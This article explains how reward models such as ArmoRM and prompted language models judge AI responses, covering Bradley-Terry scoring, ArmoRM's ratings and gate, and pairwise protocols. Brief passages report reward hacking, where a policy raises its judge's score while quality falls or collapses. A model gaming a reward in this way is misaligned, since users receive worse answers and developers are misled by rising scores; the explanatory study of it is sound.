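# Reward models such as ArmoRM and prompted language models as judges of response quality

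## What is a preference judge, and what are the two main kinds?

A preference judge is an automatic system that scores an AI model's responses to a request or picks the better of two. Developers use these judges to train language models and to compare finished ones, because both jobs require far more judgements than people can supply. Most preference judges are one of two kinds. A reward model is a language model trained on examples of preferences to output a number for each response. A prompted judge is a general language model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, that has not been trained for this task and instead gets instructions in its prompt for rating or comparing responses. Either kind is called an external judge when it is separate from the model being trained or tested.

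*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives a small example of the task. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A sympathises and lists a few things that might help, such as leaving the analysis until tomorrow. Response B explains that fear of public speaking involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. Response A is better because it responds to the user's distress, while B lectures.

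A person can settle that in seconds, but the number of such decisions is a problem. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which of nine reward models was best for training a small language model. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, so each reward model had 128,000 responses to score. At one minute per response, a person would need about a working year to score them all.

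### What the judgements are for

One use of a preference judge is labelling training data. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Frick and colleagues used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the ranking. They then trained a model on the resulting 8,000 pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference, and needs no separate reinforcement learning stage. The model being trained is called the policy.

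Judges also score responses during reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response, the judge scores it, the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. When the scores stand in for human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the scores apply to the policy's current responses rather than a fixed set of old ones. It also subtracts a penalty for length. Such precautions are common because of over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which training keeps raising the judge's score while the true quality of the responses levels off or falls.

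A judge can also be used without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, a developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. To rank whole models, researchers collect two models' responses to the same few hundred prompts and count how often the judge prefers each model's response. One judge can serve several of these purposes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) used a set of reward models and GPT-5 judges both to label pairs during DPO training and to estimate how often the trained models won.

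### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers usually build a reward model by adding a small final layer to an existing language model. The model processes the prompt and the response together, and the added layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number.

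Nobody has to tell the model what that number should be. The training data are preference pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects pairs to scores. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that A is the preferred one is

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose a reward model gives the sympathetic response above a score of 2 and the clinical one a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. This implies a 73% chance that a person would choose the sympathetic response. With equal scores the probability would be 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it would be about 0.95.

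Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so the model is corrected more in the second case.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Both responses in a training pair also answer the same prompt, so the model never learns how to compare a score for a poem with a score for an answer to a tax question. This is harmless in best-of-N sampling, where all the candidates answer one prompt, but it matters more to a developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed score.

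A multi-objective reward model predicts several named scores, such as helpfulness and safety, and combines them into one. ArmoRM, which came out in 2024 and is the main example in what follows, predicts 19 scores. Its gating network takes the prompt as input and sets the weight of each score. Because the final output is a single score, developers can use ArmoRM wherever they would use a simpler reward model.

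### Prompted judges

A prompted judge takes in a text containing the instructions, the user's request and one or more responses. It outputs text, and a short program extracts the verdict from it. The judge needs no added layer and no preference data.

The best-known judging prompt comes from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models, and Lambert reprints it in full. The judge must compare two assistants' answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It must write a short explanation before its verdict and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. The prompt is still the default for prompted judges in the software of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used it in that form in its experiments.

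In principle, changing the criteria a prompted language model uses to judge responses can be as simple as editing a sentence in its prompt, while a standard reward model usually requires new preference data and more training.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

Pointwise judging scores one response at a time, and pairwise judging compares two responses directly. An ordinary reward model learns from pairs but is pointwise after training. A prompted judge can work either way. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of both. With a pointwise prompt, the judge typically rates the response from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. With a pairwise prompt, it picks the better response, and some prompts also let it declare a tie or distinguish a tie between two good responses from a tie between two bad ones. The survey cites evidence that language models agree with people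 more closely when they compare responses than when they rate them.

Pairwise comparison has its own problems. The order of the two responses can change the verdict, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this in *JudgeBench* and counted contradictory verdicts as errors. The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly. Sixteen responses need 16 pointwise scores but form 120 pairs. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which cannot happen with a fixed set of scores.

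### Trained generative judges, and a confusion of names

Some judges, called trained generative judges, combine features of both kinds. They are language models that write out their judgements, as prompted judges do, but developers have fine-tuned them for the task, as with reward models. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, built one from small open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their judge lists the differences between two responses, sets aside the superficial ones, turns the rest into criteria, applies each criterion to both responses and then names a winner. They trained it on 50,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 comparisons that it had been getting right only some of the time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes another, built from Google's Gemma 4. It writes a helpfulness score for each response and a forced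 ranking of the two, and its training penalises disagreement between the scores and the ranking.

Researchers don't agree on what to call these judges. Lambert treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for the same thing. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, call a prompted model a generative reward model even if it was not trained to judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) instead classes reward models as a type of judge.

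| Work | Prompted judge | Trained generative judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLM-as-a-judge | generative reward model | scalar reward model |
| Huang and colleagues | general-purpose generative reward model | fine-tuned generative reward model | fine-tuned discriminative reward model |
| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | prompted generative judge | fine-tuned generative judge | discriminative judge |
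| Tan and colleagues | prompted judge | fine-tuned judge | reward model |

The names can mislead a reader who compares results across papers. On the legal questions that Huang and colleagues assembled, the most accurate judge was Claude Opus 4.7, a prompted model, at 86.9%. The best trained generative judge reached 78.3% and the best reward model 78.1%. "Generative reward models do best on legal questions" is a fair summary if the term includes prompted models, as it does for Huang and colleagues. If the term covers only trained judges, as it does for Chen and colleagues, the same sentence describes a lead of 78.3% to 78.1%.

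### What "better" can mean

A claim that one judge is more accurate than another needs a standard of what the right verdict is. Researchers use three.

Human preference is the most direct standard for a judge's accuracy. Frick and colleagues used 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the answer they prefer. A judge is accurate by this standard when it picks the same response as the voter.

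Researchers can label preference pairs without human votes by choosing questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code with unit tests, and pairing a correct response with an incorrect one. Tan and colleagues assembled 350 such pairs, all written by a single model so that style would give few clues about which response was correct. They argue that hurried crowd workers may favour the longer or more plausible answer when a question is hard. They propose judging a response first on whether it follows the instructions, then on whether it is correct, and only then on style. By this order, if a model is asked for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than a true statement about arithmetic.

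The quality of the trained model is the standard closest to what developers want, but it is also the most expensive to apply. Researchers train a policy on the judge's labels or scores and then test the policy. Frick and colleagues put their DPO-trained models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

Two judges can agree with human labels about equally often but differ in how well they identify correct answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares recent prompted judges on several tests. On MT-Bench, where the labels come from people, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 have 85% and 84% agreement. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect correctness, they score 96% and 81%.

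Judges also agree with human votes much less often than with checked labels. Lai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark made up largely of responses with a checkable fault, and 63% on the Chatbot Arena votes. Part of that gap is probably noise in the votes, because people disagree with each other. In a check by Huang and colleagues, two annotators working blind agreed only about 80% of the time on legal answers, even with written marking criteria.

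The quality of the trained model is the hardest of the three to predict. Frick and colleagues tested two sizes of the InternLM2 reward model. The larger one picked the correct response slightly more often, 63% of the time against 60%. But the policy trained on the smaller one's labels had an Arena score of 1204, compared with 1173 for the policy trained on the larger one's, a gap well outside the margin of error. Across all nine reward models, accuracy on human votes predicted the final result better than accuracy on correctness did. However, nine reward models and one base model are limited evidence for a general rule.

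Newer judges show the same thing. Lai and colleagues trained one policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B, a trained generative judge. The two judges scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its scores from that judge kept rising.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a partial explanation. Benchmark accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. In training, a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never produces has almost no effect, and a score that is too low for a mediocre response can even help by keeping the policy from settling on such responses. The harm from a judge's mistakes therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found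 a practical case in which results could fall sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base model families, even if the reward model had scored well on the benchmark.

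## How does ArmoRM turn a response into a score?

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) in two stages, which they describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. The first stage produced a layer that predicts 19 ratings of a response, such as how helpful and honest it is and how readable its code is. The second produced a gating network that weights these ratings. ArmoRM's score is the weighted sum.

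ArmoRM was designed to let people see what contributes to its scores. An ordinary reward model outputs one number, and nobody can tell from that number whether the response scored well because it was helpful or because it was long. In the ArmoRM paper's example, a score comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who could see that split could correct it.

### From text to 19 ratings

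ArmoRM first runs the prompt and the response together through its backbone, Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues took the backbone's weights from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an earlier Bradley-Terry reward model, and replaced the layer that produced its single score with a new layer.

At the last token of the response, the backbone's internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Call this list f(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response. For each of the 19 ratings, the new layer multiplies these numbers by 4,096 weights and adds up the results. With all the weights collected in a table W, the predicted ratings are

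predicted ratings = Wᵀ f(x, y)

Training looks for the W that gives the smallest average squared error:

minimise the average of ‖Wᵀ f(x, y) − r‖²

Here r is the list of the dataset's ratings for the response. The method also allows training the backbone, but Wang and colleagues kept it frozen, so they trained only about 78,000 weights.

Because the backbone is frozen, the squared error splits into 19 separate sums, one per rating, and training amounts to 19 ordinary linear regressions. The weights for honesty, for example, depend only on examples that have an honesty rating. A developer could therefore add a twentieth rating without changing the first 19, although the gating network would need retraining. However, the layer can only measure qualities that a weighted sum can extract from the backbone's 4,096 numbers.

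### Why use absolute ratings?

Many preference pairs start out as ratings. In UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, each response has ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, plus an overall score. To make a preference pair, developers compare two responses' overall scores, or the averages of their other four ratings, and label the higher-scoring response "chosen".

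Reducing a pair of ratings to a preference label discards the size of the gap, so a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. It also discards the general level, so a pair rated 4 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 1 and 2. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, points out that during training, a good response that narrowly loses to a better one therefore incurs the same kind of penalty as a very bad response.

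Regression on the ratings avoids this because the training targets are far apart for the first pair and close together for the second. The predicted ratings also have a fixed scale, whereas Bradley-Terry scores have meaning only relative to each other. A predicted honesty rating near the top of the scale should indicate an honest response whatever the prompt was. ArmoRM's final score is only partly comparable across prompts, because the weights in the sum change with the prompt.

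### Where the ratings came from

Wang and colleagues merged eight datasets with about 585,000 rated examples.

| Dataset | Examples | Ratings learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | whether the response is safe |
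| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | a single general score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a score labelled "judge-lm" |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own (it adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following) |

The datasets used different rating scales. HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4, and the paper mentions both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-10 scale for UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings linearly to between 0 and 1. BeaverTails only records whether a response is safe, so they counted "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0.

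Most training examples have only a few of the 19 ratings. A HelpSteer example has five and a BeaverTails example has one. The training loss skips the missing ratings, so an example without a safety label has no effect on the safety weights.

Some ratings look like duplicates. Both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have "helpfulness", and HelpSteer's "correctness" is close to UltraFeedback's "truthfulness". Wang and colleagues kept them separate because different judges produced them, following different instructions. HelpSteer's ratings came from 200 human annotators in the United States, and UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4.

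ArmoRM is therefore partly a distilled prompted judge. GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's responses against written criteria, as a pointwise prompted judge does, and ArmoRM, a much smaller model, learned to predict those ratings. UltraFeedback supplied about 41% of the rated examples and HelpSteer about 6%. The ArmoRM paper does not name the raters for the other datasets, but the title of the CodeUltraFeedback paper calls that dataset an "LLM-as-a-judge dataset", which suggests that GPT-4 was not the only language model that supplied ratings.

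Because the regressions are separate, ArmoRM produces two helpfulness ratings, one estimating the rating HelpSteer's annotators would have given and the other estimating GPT-4's. It combines them only in the weighted sum. Wang and colleagues report that ArmoRM beat GPT-4 judges on RewardBench, a result that partly compares ArmoRM with a source of its own training ratings.

### The verbosity penalty

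Most of the 19 ratings are strongly correlated with verbosity, so wordy responses tend to get higher ratings for almost everything. The gating network cannot cancel this out, because its weights are never negative. Wang and colleagues deal with the problem before the weighting by subtracting a share of the predicted verbosity rating from each rating:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbose

Here rᵢ is one of the predicted ratings, r_verbose is the predicted HelpSteer verbosity rating, and λᵢ is a fixed number for that rating. They chose each λᵢ so that, across the responses in UltraFeedback,

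Corr(rᵢ′, r_verbose) = 0

They measured this with Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. A correlation of zero means that more verbose responses tend to rank neither higher nor lower on the adjusted rating.

Suppose λ for helpfulness is 0.6. A long response with a helpfulness rating of 0.80 and a verbosity rating of 0.70 has an adjusted helpfulness rating of 0.80 − 0.42 = 0.38. A shorter response with ratings of 0.75 and 0.40 has an adjusted rating of 0.75 − 0.24 = 0.51. The shorter response now ranks higher, even though its original helpfulness rating was lower.

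The correction is an average over one dataset, UltraFeedback. On other kinds of prompts, the same λ may subtract too much or too little, so some length bias can remain. The penalty also depends on the predicted verbosity rating rather than a word count.

### The gating network and the final score

The gating network takes as input the backbone's internal state at the end of the prompt. Llama-3 processes text from left to right, so the response doesn't affect this state. The backbone already computes this state before it reaches the response, so the gating network adds very little computation to scoring.

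The gate itself is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 6 million weights. It produces 19 numbers, z₁ to z₁₉, and a softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₁₉))

The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings:

R = g₁r₁′ + g₂r₂′ + … + g₁₉r₁₉′

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights would be too rigid. Safety should have a large weight when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response, but it hardly matters when the prompt asks for help with a maths problem.

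Nadaf (2026) describes ArmoRM as a stress test for *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the inside of reward models, because ArmoRM has no single "reward direction". An ordinary reward model multiplies the backbone's final state by the same list of weights for every prompt. ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt, but for any one prompt the score is still a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the final state.

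All responses to a prompt therefore get the same weights. This makes the comparison between them consistent, but the gate cannot adjust the weights based on what a response contains. If a harmless-looking prompt gets a dangerous answer, the weight on safety stays low.

### Training the gate

No dataset records what the 19 weights should be, so Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs. They froze both the backbone and the rating layer and used the Bradley-Terry loss with one addition, a scaling factor β:

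loss = −log [ e^(β × R_chosen) / (e^(β × R_chosen) + e^(β × R_rejected)) ]

The scaling factor β is necessary because the ratings lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the final scores of two responses often differ by only a few hundredths. Without β, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the better-scoring response a probability close to 50% in nearly every ArmoRM comparison. Using the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 outputs instead of the gate's weights, Nadaf found average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 between the better and worse responses in four groups of RewardBench pairs. For a single-score Skywork reward model, the gaps were 4.5 to 9.4. Training starts with β at 100 and adjusts it together with the gate. β does not affect which response scores higher.

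The roughly one million pairs came from ten datasets. They include human choices, such as 93,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and 157,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, as well as 80,000 pairs from PRM-Phase-2, a dataset of step-by-step maths solutions. The largest source is again UltraFeedback, with 340,000 pairs, so GPT-4's judgments affect both ArmoRM's ratings and its weights.

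### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and only two of the 19 ratings. Response A is slightly more helpful than response B but much less safe. The ratings already include the verbosity penalty.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Score with weights 0.95 and 0.05 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.444 | 0.354 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.4255 | 0.808 |

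Suppose first that the prompt looks harmless and the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.95. Response A scores 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.33 = 0.444, and response B scores 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.91 = 0.4255. A wins by 0.0185. With β at 100, the Bradley-Terry formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.85)), a probability of about 86% that A is preferred. Without β, the probability would be 50.5%.

Now suppose the prompt concerns something dangerous and the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8. Response B then wins by 0.808 to 0.354, and the formula makes this result practically certain.

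A rating with a small weight can still matter a lot if the two responses differ widely on it. In the first case, helpfulness adds 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to A's lead, while safety subtracts 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.029. Safety has only 5% of the weight but removes more than half of the lead. If its weight rose above about 8%, B would win.

On the model's download page, Wang and colleagues use ArmoRM to score a real response from HelpSteer's validation set. The user asked for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response was a bare list of nine words, including "Stunning" twice. ArmoRM's predictions, converted back to HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, were lower than the human ratings on all five qualities but followed a similar pattern across them.

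| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| ArmoRM | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The three weights largest in magnitude for this prompt were 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. The verbosity weight is negative because ArmoRM subtracts λᵢ times r_verbose from each rating, so verbosity's total weight is its own gate weight minus the sum of all the gᵢλᵢ. The weight on code complexity is harder to explain, since the question has nothing to do with code, and it raises some doubt about whether the 19 scores measure the qualities they are named after.

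### Training cost and what the gate adds

Training ArmoRM took little compute once the backbone existed. Wang and colleagues ran the backbone over the data, saved its internal states, and fitted the 19 ratings on an ordinary processor using linear regression in Scikit-learn, a standard software package. They then trained the gate for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or about ten passes through the data. They report that training the gate took less than ten minutes on one NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. These figures exclude the compute needed to train the backbone and to run it over more than half a million examples.

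RewardBench measures how often a judge scores the better of two responses higher. The original backbone had an overall score of 83.6, and ArmoRM had 89.0. Prior Sets, a group of older test sets, has half the weight of the other categories in the overall score. Wang and colleagues also tested a version with the same 19 ratings and verbosity penalty, but with one learned set of weights for all prompts.

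| Version | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original backbone, one score | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| 19 ratings, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| 19 ratings, gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

Switching from fixed weights to the gate produced 4.1 points of the total 5.4-point gain. Most of that improvement was in Chat Hard, the category of chat comparisons that was most difficult for reward models. Using the 19 ratings with fixed weights raised the Reasoning score by about 6 points but slightly lowered the Chat Hard score.

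The experiment does not separate several possible explanations. Both versions with 19 ratings include the verbosity penalty, so its effect is unknown. Both also had new training data, and Wang and colleagues did not train an ordinary single-score layer on the same million pairs for comparison. They also did not test whether 19 named ratings work better than 19 unnamed learned scores.

Later work suggests that the training data matter a good deal. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) added a layer predicting several ratings to two existing reward models and trained both on HelpSteer2, a newer dataset of human ratings. FsfairX, the model behind ArmoRM's backbone, improved from 84.4 to 88.3 on RewardBench. A Skywork model whose earlier training had included HelpSteer2 fell from 92.5 to 92.0. Predicting several ratings helped only when the ratings contained new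 information. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Lou and colleagues also trained the backbone, so their result does not apply exactly to ArmoRM.

The same comparison also shows how soon a single-score model overtook ArmoRM. Skywork's 92.5 came from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters, released in the same year, while ArmoRM scored 90.4. (That figure is higher than the 89.0 above mainly because it leaves out Prior Sets.)

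### Other multi-objective reward models

ArmoRM was not the first reward model to predict several ratings. Nvidia's models trained on HelpSteer2 also did, but combined the ratings with fixed weights. The largest, whose backbone (Nemotron-4 340B) has more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM's, scored 89.3 on RewardBench against ArmoRM's 89.0. Fixed weights are easy to inspect, but someone has to choose them. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers of such models searched for the weights that did best on the benchmark itself, which risks leaking test data into the model.

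Two designs from later in 2024 changed what the model predicts for each quality. One of them, Dorka's Quantile Reward Model (QRM), estimates several points on the distribution of possible ratings, because a single predicted rating tends towards the average when people disagree about a response and hides the disagreement. To estimate the 90th percentile, the training loss gives nine times as much weight to an underestimate as to an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction up to a level that about 90% of ratings fall below. A gate like ArmoRM's then combines the distributions. QRM was only slightly more accurate on RewardBench, scoring 91.2 compared with the 90.8 Dorka reports for ArmoRM. Dorka also trained a policy with a reward that gave more weight to the low end of the distribution, and the policy produced fewer extremely bad responses.

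Lou and colleagues' Uncertainty-aware Reward Model, or URM, predicts a mean and a spread for each rating, on the assumption that ratings follow a normal distribution. With this method, the two models in their experiment scored 89.9 and 92.9, or 1.6 and 0.9 points higher than with plain ratings. They also trained three copies with different random seeds. A large spread within one copy suggests that people would disagree about a response's rating, while disagreement between the copies suggests that the models' training did not cover such responses well. Developers can leave both kinds of response out of the training data for a policy.

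ENCORE changed the weights. Its ratings cover ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and came from a prompted Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters, so it is a distilled prompted judge as well. Li and colleagues noticed that rules with evenly spread ratings were worse at picking the response that people preferred. They measured the spread by its entropy H, which is highest when all ratings are equally common, and found correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.84 and −0.96 on two safety datasets. They therefore set the weight of rule k to

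wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / (e^(−H₁/τ) + … + e^(−H₁₀/τ))

where τ, normally 2, controls how strongly the differences count. With only two rules, of entropy 0.5 and 2, the weights would be about 0.68 and 0.32. These weights need no training and are the same for every prompt.

On RewardBench's safety questions, ENCORE scored 88.5. With the same ratings, a gate like ArmoRM's scored 86.0 and equal weights scored 85.5. The gate's 0.5-point advantage over equal weights was much smaller than the 4.1 points it gained over fixed weights in ArmoRM, perhaps because all these prompts concern safety and there is less reason for the weights to vary. Entropy weighting works only if the developer has already chosen sensible rules, because a rule that gives every response the same rating has an entropy of zero and would get the largest weight, although it cannot separate any two responses.

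Other designs let the combination depend on the ratings themselves. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, compares three kinds of reward model. For one of them, developers first train the model to predict helpfulness and harmlessness, then freeze those parts and train a small network to turn the two scores into one. Unlike ArmoRM's gate, which takes only the prompt as input, this network takes the scores, so in principle it could learn to reject any response with a very low harmlessness score, however helpful. On the website of RLHFlow, the project that released ArmoRM, Li (2025) uses HelpSteer2's five ratings in decision trees that predict which of two responses various language models prefer. A decision tree can also express such a rule, because it applies conditions one after another instead of adding up weighted scores.

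*IntelliAsk* (2026) still predicts separate ratings from a frozen language model, in this case OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Its reward model judges questions about research papers, using a separate small network for each quality, trained on human annotations. These networks are more complex than ArmoRM's linear layer and take in the states of the last 50 tokens instead of just one. They also choose among rating categories rather than predicting a number.

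The sparse mixture-of-experts models of 2026 drop the named ratings. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a gate and several scoring layers, called experts, on preference pairs alone. With the usual training, the experts became nearly alike and the gate weighted them almost evenly. The researchers then added three terms to the loss. The first rewards putting most of the weight on few experts for each prompt, the second rewards using all experts about equally often overall, and the third penalises experts whose preferences are correlated.

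They tested this on questions from Reddit with five experts. The experts came to specialise in academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions, although the training data had no topic labels. A question about letting chopped garlic rest before cooking gave 88% of the weight to the cooking expert. Among the 50 test questions that gave each expert the most weight, 85% belonged to that expert's main topic, compared with 61% without the added terms. With these terms, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a single-score model. This method avoids the expense of collecting ratings, but its experts correspond to topics, whereas ArmoRM's ratings correspond to qualities such as honesty, so a high score from the cooking expert does not explain what was good about a response.

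Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Beyond Routing Weights* with a measure called contribution contrast, which multiplies an expert's weight by the difference between its scores for the two responses. This accounts for cases like the invented example above, where safety had 5% of the weight but removed more than half of A's lead. They apply the three added terms to these products instead of the weights. To describe an expert, they collect the response pairs with the largest products and have a language model summarise what the preferred responses have in common. On Reddit data, the expert and the full model gave the same response the higher score in 93% of the pairs chosen this way, compared with 78% of the pairs chosen by weight alone from the same model.

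## How does a prompted language model judge responses?

A prompted judge consists of a language model and a protocol. The protocol includes the wording of the prompt, any extra material in it, and a rule for turning the model's text into a verdict. Two developers can build quite different judges from the same model.

The RewardBench 2 rating prompt follows a typical pointwise protocol. It lists the same qualities as the MT-Bench prompt, and the judge must write a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. To compare four responses, the developer calls the judge once for each and picks the response with the highest rating.

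*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used a shorter pairwise protocol with GPT-5.6 and two Claude models. The prompt tells the judge to prioritize correctness, then the user's explicit instructions, then helpfulness, and not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone. The judge outputs only the winner and the probability that response A is better, with no explanation.

Models don't always give their verdict in the requested format. The software behind *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tries several patterns in turn to find the verdict and records it as missing if none matches. Most of these failures come from small models. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues found in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) that a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters broke the format in 3% to 7% of comparisons, compared with less than 1% for the 4-billion-parameter version.

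### Swapping the order

Developers who run a pairwise comparison in both orders need a rule for contradictory verdicts. JudgeBench counts them as errors. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes another rule, which is to call the result a tie.

A third option is to average the judge's probabilities across the two orders before deciding. If the judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second, the two verdicts contradict each other, but the average is 65%, so A wins. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on RewardBench with Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer A, B or tie. Accuracy was 56.7% when combining the verdicts from the two orders and 73.1% when combining the probabilities before reaching a verdict.

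The order of the two responses matters less with the strongest current judges. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 changed their verdicts on less than 3% of JudgeBench pairs when Subramanian swapped the order.

### From pairs to a ranking

With more than two responses, a developer has to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. The simplest method is to compare every pair and count wins. This fails when the verdicts are circular. For example, if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each response has one win. The judge's probabilities for each pair can still settle the order.

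| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.30 | – | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.40 | – | 0.95 |

The totals give the ranking A, C, B, even though the judge prefers B to C in a direct comparison. Another method finds the Bradley-Terry scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. It gives the same order if every pair is compared the same number of times, but it also works when some pairs are never compared.

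Comparing all pairs among 16 responses in both orders takes 240 calls. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, but it finds a winner rather than a full ranking. Developers can also put all the responses into one prompt and ask for a ranked list, a method called listwise judging. When Wang, Zhang and Choi did this with GPT-4o on MT-Bench, the list agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs, compared with 83.2% for pointwise ratings. Accuracy fell when the model had to write out every pairwise verdict before the list, but asking for the list directly was the method most sensitive to the order of the responses in the prompt.

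### Why one rating is noisy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and then samples one. A judge that gives a response 8 on one call may therefore give it 9 on the next, with exactly the same prompt. Here are invented ratings for two responses over eight calls:

| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.25 |
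| Response B | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.75 |

Over eight calls, A leads by half a point, but a developer who made only the first call would see a tie at 8, and one who made only the fifth would choose B.

Averaging reduces random error. If single ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of k independent ratings has a standard deviation of σ/√k, so averaging eight calls cuts it by almost two thirds. Averaging also makes the scale finer. The average of eight whole-number ratings can fall on any eighth of a point, so exact ties become rare.

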